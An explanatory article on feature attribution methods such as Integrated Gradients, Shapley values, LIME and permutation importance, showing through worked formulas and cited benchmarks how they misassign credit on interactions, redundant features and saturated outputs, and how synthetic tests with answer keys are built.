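# How feature attribution methods fail on planted interactions, redundant features and saturated outputs

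## What attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods aim to explain the output of a trained machine learning model. The model takes in features, such as a patient's symptoms or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability of flu. An attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. Engineers use the scores to find bugs, and auditors use them to check whether a model depends on something it should ignore.

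Attribution scores are hard to check. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that they could not think of an experimental test that distinguished between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data. One way to address this is to build an artificial task with decisive inputs chosen in advance, then check whether the scores identify them. Several popular methods fail on such tasks in recurring ways, and the failures follow fairly directly from the methods' formulas.

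### One prediction or a whole dataset

Most attribution methods explain one prediction, while permutation importance and refit removal rank features over a dataset. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu in one patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, with a weight for each. A doctor can use that list to decide whether to trust this diagnosis, but it doesn't show which symptoms matter most to the model's accuracy across all of a hospital's patients. The two rankings can differ a good deal, because a rare symptom may determine the diagnosis for the few patients who have it and hardly affect the overall error rate.

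Explaining one prediction usually requires something to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Attribution methods often represent that absence with a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image or a row of zeros. In the formulas that follow, $f$ is the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$.

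### Scores from gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves by a tiny amount and the other features stay put:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, as an estimate of how much the feature added to the output, counting from zero:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

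Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a model of two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the money in investment A plus 10 times the money in investment B. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go to B. But if a person put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B, 105,000 dollars of the final capital came from A and only 10,000 from B, so gradient times input ranks A far ahead. Both rankings are correct, but a reader would be wrong to use the gradient to judge which investment contributed more, or gradient times input to decide where the next dollar should go.

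Both scores look at the model at a single point. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output between baseline and input. This property is called completeness, and gradient times input lacks it on most models.

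### Scores from removing features

Single-feature removal replaces one feature in the fixed model and measures how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x'_i, x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ means all the features except $i$, at their actual values. In work on images, this method is usually called occlusion. It needs only one extra run of the model per feature, but it tests each feature only when all the others are present.

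The Shapley value tests a feature in every possible company. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley value also satisfies completeness. Exact calculation takes a lot of compute because 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Software therefore tends to sample the subsets.

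LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches features off at random, runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights $w_i$ serve as the scores:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \Big( f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

Each $z$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which features stayed on, and $x_z$ is the matching altered input. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes altered inputs closer to the original count for more. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing only ten features a nonzero weight.

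### Scores over a dataset

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the rows of a dataset and measures how much worse the fixed model predicts:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(y^k, f(\tilde{x}^k)\big) - L\big(y^k, f(x^k)\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, $y^k$ is the correct answer for row $k$, and $\tilde{x}^k$ is row $k$ with its value of feature $i$ replaced by the value from another row chosen at random. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a ratio instead of the difference, so a score of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a score of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

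Refit removal trains a new model $f_{-i}$ without the feature and measures the loss of accuracy. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it under the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(y^k, f_{-i}(x^k_{-i})\big) - L\big(y^k, f(x^k)\big) \Big]$$

Refit removal differs from permutation importance only in the first term. Shuffling a feature worsens the predictions of a model that had learned to use it. Refit removal trains a new model without the feature, and that model can learn to predict from the others, so the score measures what the feature adds to the rest of the data.

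### A model on which the methods agree

The function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 4 at the input (1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0).

The gradient is (3,1) everywhere, and since both features equal 1, gradient times input is also (3,1). Integrated Gradients averages this constant gradient and gives (3,1) too. Single-feature removal gives $x_1$ a score of 3, because setting it to zero drops the output from 4 to 1, and gives $x_2$ a score of 1, because setting it to zero drops the output from 4 to 3. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 3 and then to 4, and adding $x_2$ first raises it from 0 to 1 and then to 4, so $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds 1 in both orders. LIME without its penalty also recovers (3,1), because a linear fit to a linear model is exact.

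The dataset methods give the same ranking on a different scale. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is squared error, shuffling $x_1$ raises the loss by 4.5 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 0.5. Refitting without $x_1$ raises the loss by 2.25, and refitting without $x_2$ raises it by 0.25. Both ratios are nine to one, the square of three to one.

### What stands in for a removed feature

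The agreement on (3,1) depends on the baseline. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so "removing" a feature means putting something else in its place, and the definition of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula leaves open what. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this gap undoes the usual case for the method. Its defenders cite a theorem that only the Shapley value meets certain reasonable conditions, but every way of filling in the missing features yields its own Shapley value. Three are in common use:

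- Replacement from a baseline takes the missing values from one reference input: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$, where $\bar{S}$ is the set of missing features.
- Marginal replacement draws them from the dataset without regard to the features that stayed, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$.
- Conditional replacement draws only values that are likely given the features that stayed: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

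For the same model, $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1,1), changing the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) changes the scores from (3,1) to (0,1), because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline value. Under marginal replacement, the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$ (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). If each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, both means are 0.5 and the scores are (1.5, 0.5).

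With conditional replacement, the scores also depend on how the features are related. Let $q$ be the share of the data in which $x_2$ matches $x_1$. With neither feature known, the expected output is 2. Learning only that $x_1 = 1$ raises it to $3 + q$, because $x_2$ is now probably 1 too, while learning only that $x_2 = 1$ raises it to $1 + 3q$. With both known, it is 4. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of $2 - q$ and $x_2$ a score of $q$. For independent features, $q$ is 0.5 and the scores are the same as under marginal replacement, (1.5, 0.5). At $q = 0.9$ they are (1.1, 0.9). When the features always match, they are (1, 1), so the three-to-one ratio disappears even though the model is unchanged.

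Researchers disagree about how to fill in removed features. In *Explaining by Removing*, a survey of 26 methods that work by removing features, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In practice, marginal replacement can also give the model inputs unlike any it was trained on, such as (1,0) when $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Permutation importance has the same weakness because it shuffles features without regard to the others. Critics of conditional replacement object that it mixes facts about the data into what should be an account of the model.

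### Why testers plant interactions, copies and saturation

Once the baseline is fixed, testing on $3x_1 + x_2$ cannot show which method is better. The same is almost true of any additive function, meaning a sum of separate terms $h_i(x_i)$, each of one feature. Single-feature removal gives feature $i$ the score $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$. The Shapley value is the same, since the feature adds that amount in every order, and so is the Integrated Gradients score, since the term's slope depends only on $x_i$. Gradient times input also gives this score when the terms are straight lines and the baseline is zero. One number per feature cannot record what features do jointly, and Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient methods they compared, along with single-feature removal, correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features only where the model behaves linearly.

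So testers build tasks that break additivity or flatten the output. Three properties do most of the work.

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, when a hall light has a switch at each end, flicking one switch up turns the light on or off depending on the position of the other. If the light is on only when exactly one switch is up, the rule is an exclusive-or (XOR).

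Features are redundant when they contain the same decisive information, so that any one of them is enough. For example, a form that asks for both age and date of birth collects redundant features.

An output is saturated when it has levelled off, so small changes to an input no longer affect it.

A small function can show what each property does. All scores in this table are for the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0).

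| Function | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value | Single-feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: $3x_1 + x_2$ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Interaction: $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| Redundancy: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
| Saturation: $3x_1 + x_2$, capped at 1 | (0, 0) | (¾, ¼) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |

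Single-feature removal assigns a total credit of 2 on the product $x_1 x_2$, whose output is 1, because removing either feature reduces the output to zero. On the redundant function it assigns no credit, because either feature alone produces the full output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the two methods that satisfy completeness, give different attributions on the capped function. The output rises only along the first quarter of the straight path, and Integrated Gradients splits that rise three to one between the features. Shapley values split the credit equally, because whichever feature is added first raises the output to the cap by itself.

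A planted task is built to have one or more of these properties. The tester writes the rule that produces the correct answers, and so knows in advance which inputs determine them. The tester usually trains a model on the task, computes attributions and compares them with the rule. The failures show up as three symptoms.

A split of credit is arbitrary when it depends on something outside the rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the product $x_1 x_2$. At the input (1,1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0,0) and (0,1) from the baseline (1,0). Redundant copies make the problem worse, because different models can then fit the data equally well. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, then $3x_1 + x_2$, $4x_1$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ give identical outputs on every row of data, yet with a zero baseline their scores at (1,1) are (3,1),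 (4,0) and (2,2). Which model training produces may depend on little more than its random starting point. Fisher and colleagues discuss this as the Rashomon effect.

Missed features are decisive inputs with scores at or near zero, as in the (0,0) entries of the table.

The opposite error, giving credit to irrelevant inputs, is the hardest to define. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case with two features, $x$ and $y$, and the model $y^2$, which ignores $x$. In their data, $x = 5$ occurs only in a rare row where $y = 5$ too. For that row, the Shapley value with conditional replacement gives $x$ and $y$ the same score, about 11, because learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5. A defender of conditional replacement can answer that $x$ does carry that information, so whether the score is an error depends on what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*,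 distinguish statistical, predictive, functional and causal senses of the word.

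## Deciding which inputs deserve credit

A tester has to state the right answer before running any attribution method, and the planted rule alone does not determine it. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, describe a doctor who has biomarker measurements and a record of who has the disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers carry any information about the disease, which ones the best prediction needs, or whether some set of other markers could replace a particular one. If two biomarkers carry the same information, both are informative, but dropping either one alone does not worsen the prediction. No importance score can answer more than one of these questions, so a test that does not specify the question may mark a correct score as a failure.

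### Five senses of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues define what it means for a feature to deserve no credit, but not how much credit a feature deserves. Even "no credit" has five reasonable definitions. Below, $Y$ is the target, $X_j$ is the feature in question and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features.

- A feature is functionally irrelevant if the function $f$ never depends on it, so that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ and every input $x$.
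- It is marginally irrelevant if knowing it alone reveals nothing about the target: $I(X_j; Y) = 0$. Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent.
- It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing for someone who already knows all the other features: $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$.
- It is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it: $R^*_{-j} = R^*$. "Best" means best within a chosen family, such as linear models.
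- It is causally irrelevant if forcing it to different values leaves the distribution of the target unchanged: $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = b))$ for all $a$ and $b$.

The functional definition also has a weaker, local form, which requires only a zero gradient at one input, as when the output is saturated.

The next table applies the definitions to three kinds of input. The XOR's inputs are two independent fair coin flips. The exact copy always equals another feature that determines the target. The noisy proxy is a decisive feature plus noise, and the rule does not use the proxy. The risk-based row assumes a family of models flexible enough to learn the rule.

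| Sense | Input of an XOR | Exact copy | Noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Relevant | Depends on the function | Irrelevant |
| Marginal | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional | Relevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | Relevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | Irrelevant | Depends on the mechanism | Irrelevant |

Two XOR inputs together determine the target, although either one alone leaves it at even odds. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of each other, we cannot tell from the data whether the rule is $x_2$ or the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because both rules give the same output. $x_1$ is functionally relevant only if the rule is the average.

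In the causal entry for XOR, neither input counts as a cause, because the definition compares whole distributions of the target. Forcing one input to be true leaves the other equally likely to be true or false, so the target is still true half the time. A tester who wants XOR inputs to count as causes has to hold one input fixed while changing the other, which always flips the answer.

Raskutti and colleagues also prove conditions under which the definitions agree. The functional and conditional senses coincide if the target is an exact and suitably smooth function of the features and no feature is determined by the others. The marginal and causal senses coincide if the feature's values were assigned at random. The conditional and risk-based senses coincide if the loss rewards a correct probability for every outcome and the family of models is rich enough. The last condition can easily fail.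 Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and $Y$ both equal $X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_1$ provides, but a linear model predicts far worse without $X_2$ because it cannot compute the square of $X_1$.

### Ten mechanisms under five definitions

Raskutti and colleagues generated data from ten mechanisms, D1 to D10, to see how much the definition matters in practice. Each mechanism has 18 features, of which six are structured and twelve are independent noise inputs, irrelevant under every definition. They drew seven datasets at each of three sample sizes, 50, 500 and 5000, with both continuous and yes-or-no targets (only continuous ones for D10). The last column gives their labels.

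| Task | What sets the target | Structured inputs labelled irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| D1 Linear | Sum of the six inputs | None |
| D2 Quadratic | Sum of their squares | None |
| D3 Pairwise products | Products of three pairs | None |
| D4 Grouped parity | Whether the signs match in each of three pairs | All six: marginal |
| D5 Proxies | Three inputs, each with a noisy proxy | Proxies: all senses but marginal |
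| D6 Confounding | Hidden causes that also drive the six inputs | All six: causal |
| D7 Mediated chains | Last link in each of two chains of three | Earlier links: conditional, risk-based, functional |
| D8 Redundant pairs | Averages of three nearly identical pairs | Second members: conditional, risk-based, causal |
| D9 Quadratic proxy | Squares of three inputs, each with a noisy ready-made square | Ready-made squares: conditional, functional, causal |
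| D10 Changing spread | Three inputs set the mean, three set the spread | Spread inputs: risk-based, functional |

Two of the causal labels do not follow from the definition. Grouped parity is an XOR of signs, so forcing one input leaves the distribution of the target unchanged, yet all six inputs are labelled causally relevant. In D8 the target averages both members of each pair, so forcing the second member would change the target, but that member is labelled causally irrelevant. The other labels for D4, D5 and D8 are sound, except that slight noise keeps the pairs in D8 from being exact copies.

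For Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which explain whatever function they are given, the researchers used the true function in place of a fitted model so that fitting errors could not distort the scores. For refit removal and the related methods SAGE and MinShap, they instead estimated the losses with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, or, in D9, with linear models. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance over a dataset instead of to one output. MinShap computes the same contributions as SAGE but keeps the smallest one instead of the average. The comparison also included Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

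Each method's grade was the share of its total credit that fell on irrelevant features. Changing the definition of "irrelevant" changed the list of those features but not the credit each feature received.

Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients did well on grouped parity (D4). This is expected for permutation importance, since shuffling one input changes its pair's result about half the time. It is more puzzling for Integrated Gradients, because the true function is flat except where an input changes sign. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula gives every feature a score of zero. The nonzero scores presumably come from numerical gradients that stepped across a jump.

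Lasso did badly on D4 because no linear function of the inputs predicts parity. Refit removal can detect parity inputs in principle, but the boosted trees did not learn the interactions well enough for them to show up in the loss. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero. A parity input adds nothing to a set that lacks its partner, so its minimum contribution is zero. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) prove in *MinShap* that a zero score identifies a redundant feature, provided that any feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to every larger set. XOR violates this condition.

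On the proxies (D5), Lasso gave all three proxies zero weight and beat the risk-based methods under every definition. MinShap again gave every feature zero, this time because of estimation error. When its proxy is present, a decisive input improves the prediction only slightly, and taking the smallest of many noisy estimates reduces that small benefit to zero. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance cannot credit a proxy here because the true function does not use it. A trained model might well use the proxies, so the design favors both methods.

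On the redundant pairs (D8), Integrated Gradients and permutation importance gave the copies high scores, and Lasso gave them zero. The high scores are correct under the functional definition, while zero is correct under the conditional and risk-based definitions. Refit removal failed even under the functional and marginal definitions. A model refit without one member of a pair performs almost as well using the other, so all six structured inputs scored close to zero, about the same as the scores that estimation error gave the noise inputs.

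Raskutti and colleagues mention SAGE by name only when discussing the mediated chains (D7), where it did worse than every other method. An example from Zheng and Raskutti shows why. In a chain where $X_1$ plus noise gives $X_2$, $X_2$ plus noise gives $X_3$, and $X_3$ plus noise gives the target, a model that has $X_3$ gains nothing from the other two. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for $X_3$, because each improves the prediction when it is added before the features that follow it in the chain. Shapley values average over every order of adding features, so a proxy gets credit from every set that lacks the decisive input.

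### The smallest sufficient set and all informative inputs

When some inputs are copies of others, the answer key can defensibly be either the smallest set of inputs that is enough to predict the target or the set of all inputs that carry information about it. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example with five true-or-false features where these two sets differ. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the target is the XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Most people would call $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ relevant, but none of four published definitions gave that answer. Under two of them, only $X_1$ is relevant, because $X_2$ and $X_4$ can replace each other. Under the marginal definition, no feature is relevant. Under the remaining definition, all five are relevant, even $X_3$ and $X_5$, because it counts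 any feature that changes the probabilities of the target and the other features taken together.

John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it always lowers accuracy, as with $X_1$. A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but adds information to some subset of the others, as with $X_2$ and $X_4$. The full set of informative inputs contains all three, while a smallest sufficient set contains $X_1$ and either $X_2$ or $X_4$. Feature selection researchers call finding the full set the all-relevant problem and finding a smallest set the minimal-optimal problem, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains.

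Since there can be several smallest sets, a tester should not penalise a method for crediting $X_4$ instead of $X_2$. Whether a feature is redundant also depends on the set chosen. *Theoretical Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2016) gives an example in which a feature is redundant given one smallest set and belongs to another. Testing features one at a time for conditional relevance does not solve this, because in the five-feature example it keeps only $X_1$, which predicts nothing on its own.

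A smallest set can also be useless. John and colleagues point out that in a table of medical records, a patient's social security number alone determines every diagnosis, but a model that learned from it would do very poorly on new patients. The smallest set suits someone who has to pay for each measurement, while an auditor looking for every route by which a protected attribute could enter a model needs the full set. Neither set determines how much credit each copy should get, and there are competing rules for dividing it.

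### Should scores describe the model or the data?

Researchers disagree about whether attributions should describe the model, as in the functional definition, or the data, as in the marginal and conditional definitions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that scores explaining a refused loan should describe the model. The applicant wants to know what led to the refusal and what to change. The bank's model made the decision, so a feature it never uses cannot be part of the answer, however closely that feature correlates with those it does use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features in a health survey of 25,535 people. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the four, while marginal replacement gave it none.

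In planted tests, it also makes sense for attributions to describe the model, because training may not produce the planted rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore favours handcrafted models, whose workings the tester knows exactly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the correct answer as whatever influences the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships.

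*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using the data to decide which inputs deserve credit. People use attributions to catch faulty models, discover scientific relationships and decide what to change in the world. All of these uses require knowing how the features relate to the target, which the model's formula does not show. The same weight can add a separate piece of evidence when the features are independent, but only cancel noise in another feature when they are correlated (a feature used this way is called a suppressor). Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature a nonzero score only if that feature by itself is statistically associated with the target.

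Scores of this kind are useful in biology, where a researcher looking for the genes behind a drug response does not care which of several correlated genes one model happened to pick. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and planted a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. When they explained a Lasso model of the response, conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did. The choice of model also matters, because an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, spreads the credit even under marginal replacement.

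Both positions have an awkward case, and for the statistical association property it is XOR. Neither input is associated with the target by itself, so a method that credits the two decisive inputs violates the property. Testers who define importance by the data therefore have to consider features jointly, and some do. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) defines importance as a statistical relationship with the target and treats the pixels that the planted shapes occupy as important, including in its XOR task.

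Scores that describe the model can mislead about the data when the model contains correlated features that cancel out. Ewald and colleagues planted a rule in which the target depended on $X_4$ and $X_5$, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost identical and unrelated to the target. They trained a linear model with pairwise interactions, which explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. It contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero on any real row. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so permutation importance credited both. These scores correctly show that the model uses both features, but wrongly suggest that the target depends on them. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to marginal replacement in risk management on similar grounds, because it can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

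Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. That seems correct for planted tests too, as long as the tester chooses before seeing any scores. A tester can also check both, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does by running every synthetic experiment twice. The first run uses the true function as the model, so any error comes from the attribution method. The second uses fitted models, which add their own mistakes, including interactions that the true function lacks.

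### When the answer key is itself an attribution formula

Haufe and colleagues complain that the problem many attribution methods solve is defined only by the method itself. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, never specified which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlighted counted as important. A benchmark can have the same flaw if its "true" scores come from an attribution formula.

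*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a form of gradient times input that first removes from the gradient the directions in which the model's output rarely changes. On the benchmark's two nonlinear tasks, the true attribution is also gradient times input, calculated from the planted function. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation with the true attribution on both tasks. On the interaction task it reached 0.534, against 0.466 for SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values.

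The resemblance does not guarantee the best score, since plain gradient times input scored only 0.431. The more serious problem is that the answer key has the same faults as the formula. One of the planted functions contains the term $\sin(x_0)$. At $x_0 = \pi/2$ the sine peaks and its slope is zero, so the key gives this term no credit, even though it has risen from 0 to 1 since $x_0 = 0$. A method that credited the rise would score lower. Katakam also reports the share of credit that falls on noise inputs, which avoids the problem because noise inputs deserve no credit under any definition. AGOP-IxG still beat SHAP on this measure in the interaction task, with 40% of its credit on noise inputs against SHAP's 50%.

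*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) released XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets that includes a metric called GT-Shapley. The metric measures how closely a method's scores correlate with exact Shapley values. Liu and colleagues recommend it for comparing methods that aim to approximate Shapley values, and it is fair for that purpose. But it cannot be used to show that Shapley values are the right answer, and the exact values change with the choice between marginal and conditional replacement. The library's faithfulness metric correlates the scores with the effect of replacing one feature at a time. This is single-feature removal, which gives no credit to either of two redundant inputs.

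The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has a milder version of the flaw. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set them to their average values one at a time and recorded how fast the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much faster with the ranking from marginal replacement than with the ranking from conditional replacement. But this result was almost certain, because the model was linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's Shapley value under marginal replacement was exactly the change that the experiment measured.

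A tester can avoid this circularity by having the answer key describe the planted rule, for instance by stating that $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the target and the noise inputs do not. If the rule does not determine how two inputs should share the credit, the key should not specify their shares.

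## Building the test and scoring the results

A test with two decisive inputs and six noise inputs has every part that a larger one needs. The tester works in this order:

1. Write the rule and the answer key. In this example the target is the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the key lists those two inputs as decisive.
2. Generate balanced data, with every combination of input values where that is feasible.
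3. Add noise inputs, here $x_3$ to $x_8$.
4. Obtain a model, by training one or by setting its weights by hand.
5. Confirm that the model follows the rule.
6. Run the attribution methods.
7. Score their output against the key.

### Balanced data and noise inputs

A model trained on unbalanced data can score well without using both inputs. If $x_2$ is true in 90% of rows, the XOR is the opposite of $x_1$ in those rows, so a model can reach 90% accuracy while ignoring $x_2$. When every combination of inputs occurs equally often, a model has to use both to be accurate.

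Eight binary inputs have only 256 combinations, so the tester can include them all. Each noise input is then exactly uncorrelated with the target. In a random sample of 50 rows, a noise input typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the target, positive or negative, by chance. A model may learn that correlation, and a method that credits the noise input would then describe the model correctly. Noise inputs should also have the same range of values as the inputs that determine the target. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the input's value, so a large value can give a noise input a noticeable score even when its slope is negligible.

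Images have too many pixels for this, but a tester can still cover every combination of objects. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SMERF, made of 64-by-64 pixel images with white shapes on black. Each image contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which makes 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues generate as many images of each combination as they need, with the shapes placed at random, and change the rule by changing the labels. Under one of their seven rules, the label is 1 only when both boxes are present. Under another, the large box decides the label if the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. A shape can therefore decide the label under one rule and be irrelevant under another, which makes it a better control than a shape that never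 matters.

### Trained models that solve the task another way

A trained model can classify every input correctly without using the features listed in the key. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one at the edge, and the other had a circle in each place. The trained network classified both images correctly. It was also right every time when shown only the edge shapes, but it did no better than chance when shown only the center shapes. A key that listed all the shapes would have penalised a method for correctly ignoring the center.

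Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tried to avoid the problem with a weaker requirement. Their dataset, BAM, contains 100,000 images of cut-out objects, such as dogs, pasted into photographs of scenes, such as bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and required only that an attribution method give the object more credit in the object network than in the scene network. This requirement is sound because, when the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly.

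BAM also includes a finer comparison, but its answer key is weaker. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, the first on images with a dog in one scene class, the second with a dog in two, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter most when it appeared in the fewest classes, because a dog that appears only in bamboo forests identifies the scene. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the background still matches the scene label, so a network could use the background alone however well the dog predicts the label. BAM's own checks suggest that the objection is partly right. The network trained with the dog in only one class recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and still recognised 78% without it. This loss stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points as the number of classes with a dog rose from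 one to six, then fell to almost nothing at seven. An answer key that assumes the dog's importance declines steadily is wrong about four of the nine neighbouring pairs of networks.

Zhou and colleagues found a more serious flaw in a dog-versus-bird dataset by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. The answer key assigned all the credit to the background because a network could classify the images from that alone. But a network trained on the same data also reached high accuracy from the animal alone, so it could have been using the animal.

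Their own remedy is to make the original features useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to the photographs whose new label was positive. A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r$ is 0.5. A network that then labels 95% of 200 test photographs correctly must be using the watermark, because the chance of scoring that high by luck is negligible. About 70% of the networks they trained reached that accuracy, and they discarded the rest. This test covers the watermark as a whole, so it cannot show which of its letters the network uses or, similarly, which of several redundant copies of a feature a model uses.

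### Setting the weights by hand

A tester who writes the weights knows what the network computes. In AttributionLab's main task, the network has to say which of several colors covers the most pixels. Its building block recognises a single whole number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

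ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three $I_N$ blocks, one each for the red, green and blue values, recognize a color, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a colored patch counts equally, so the answer key gives each one the same attribution.

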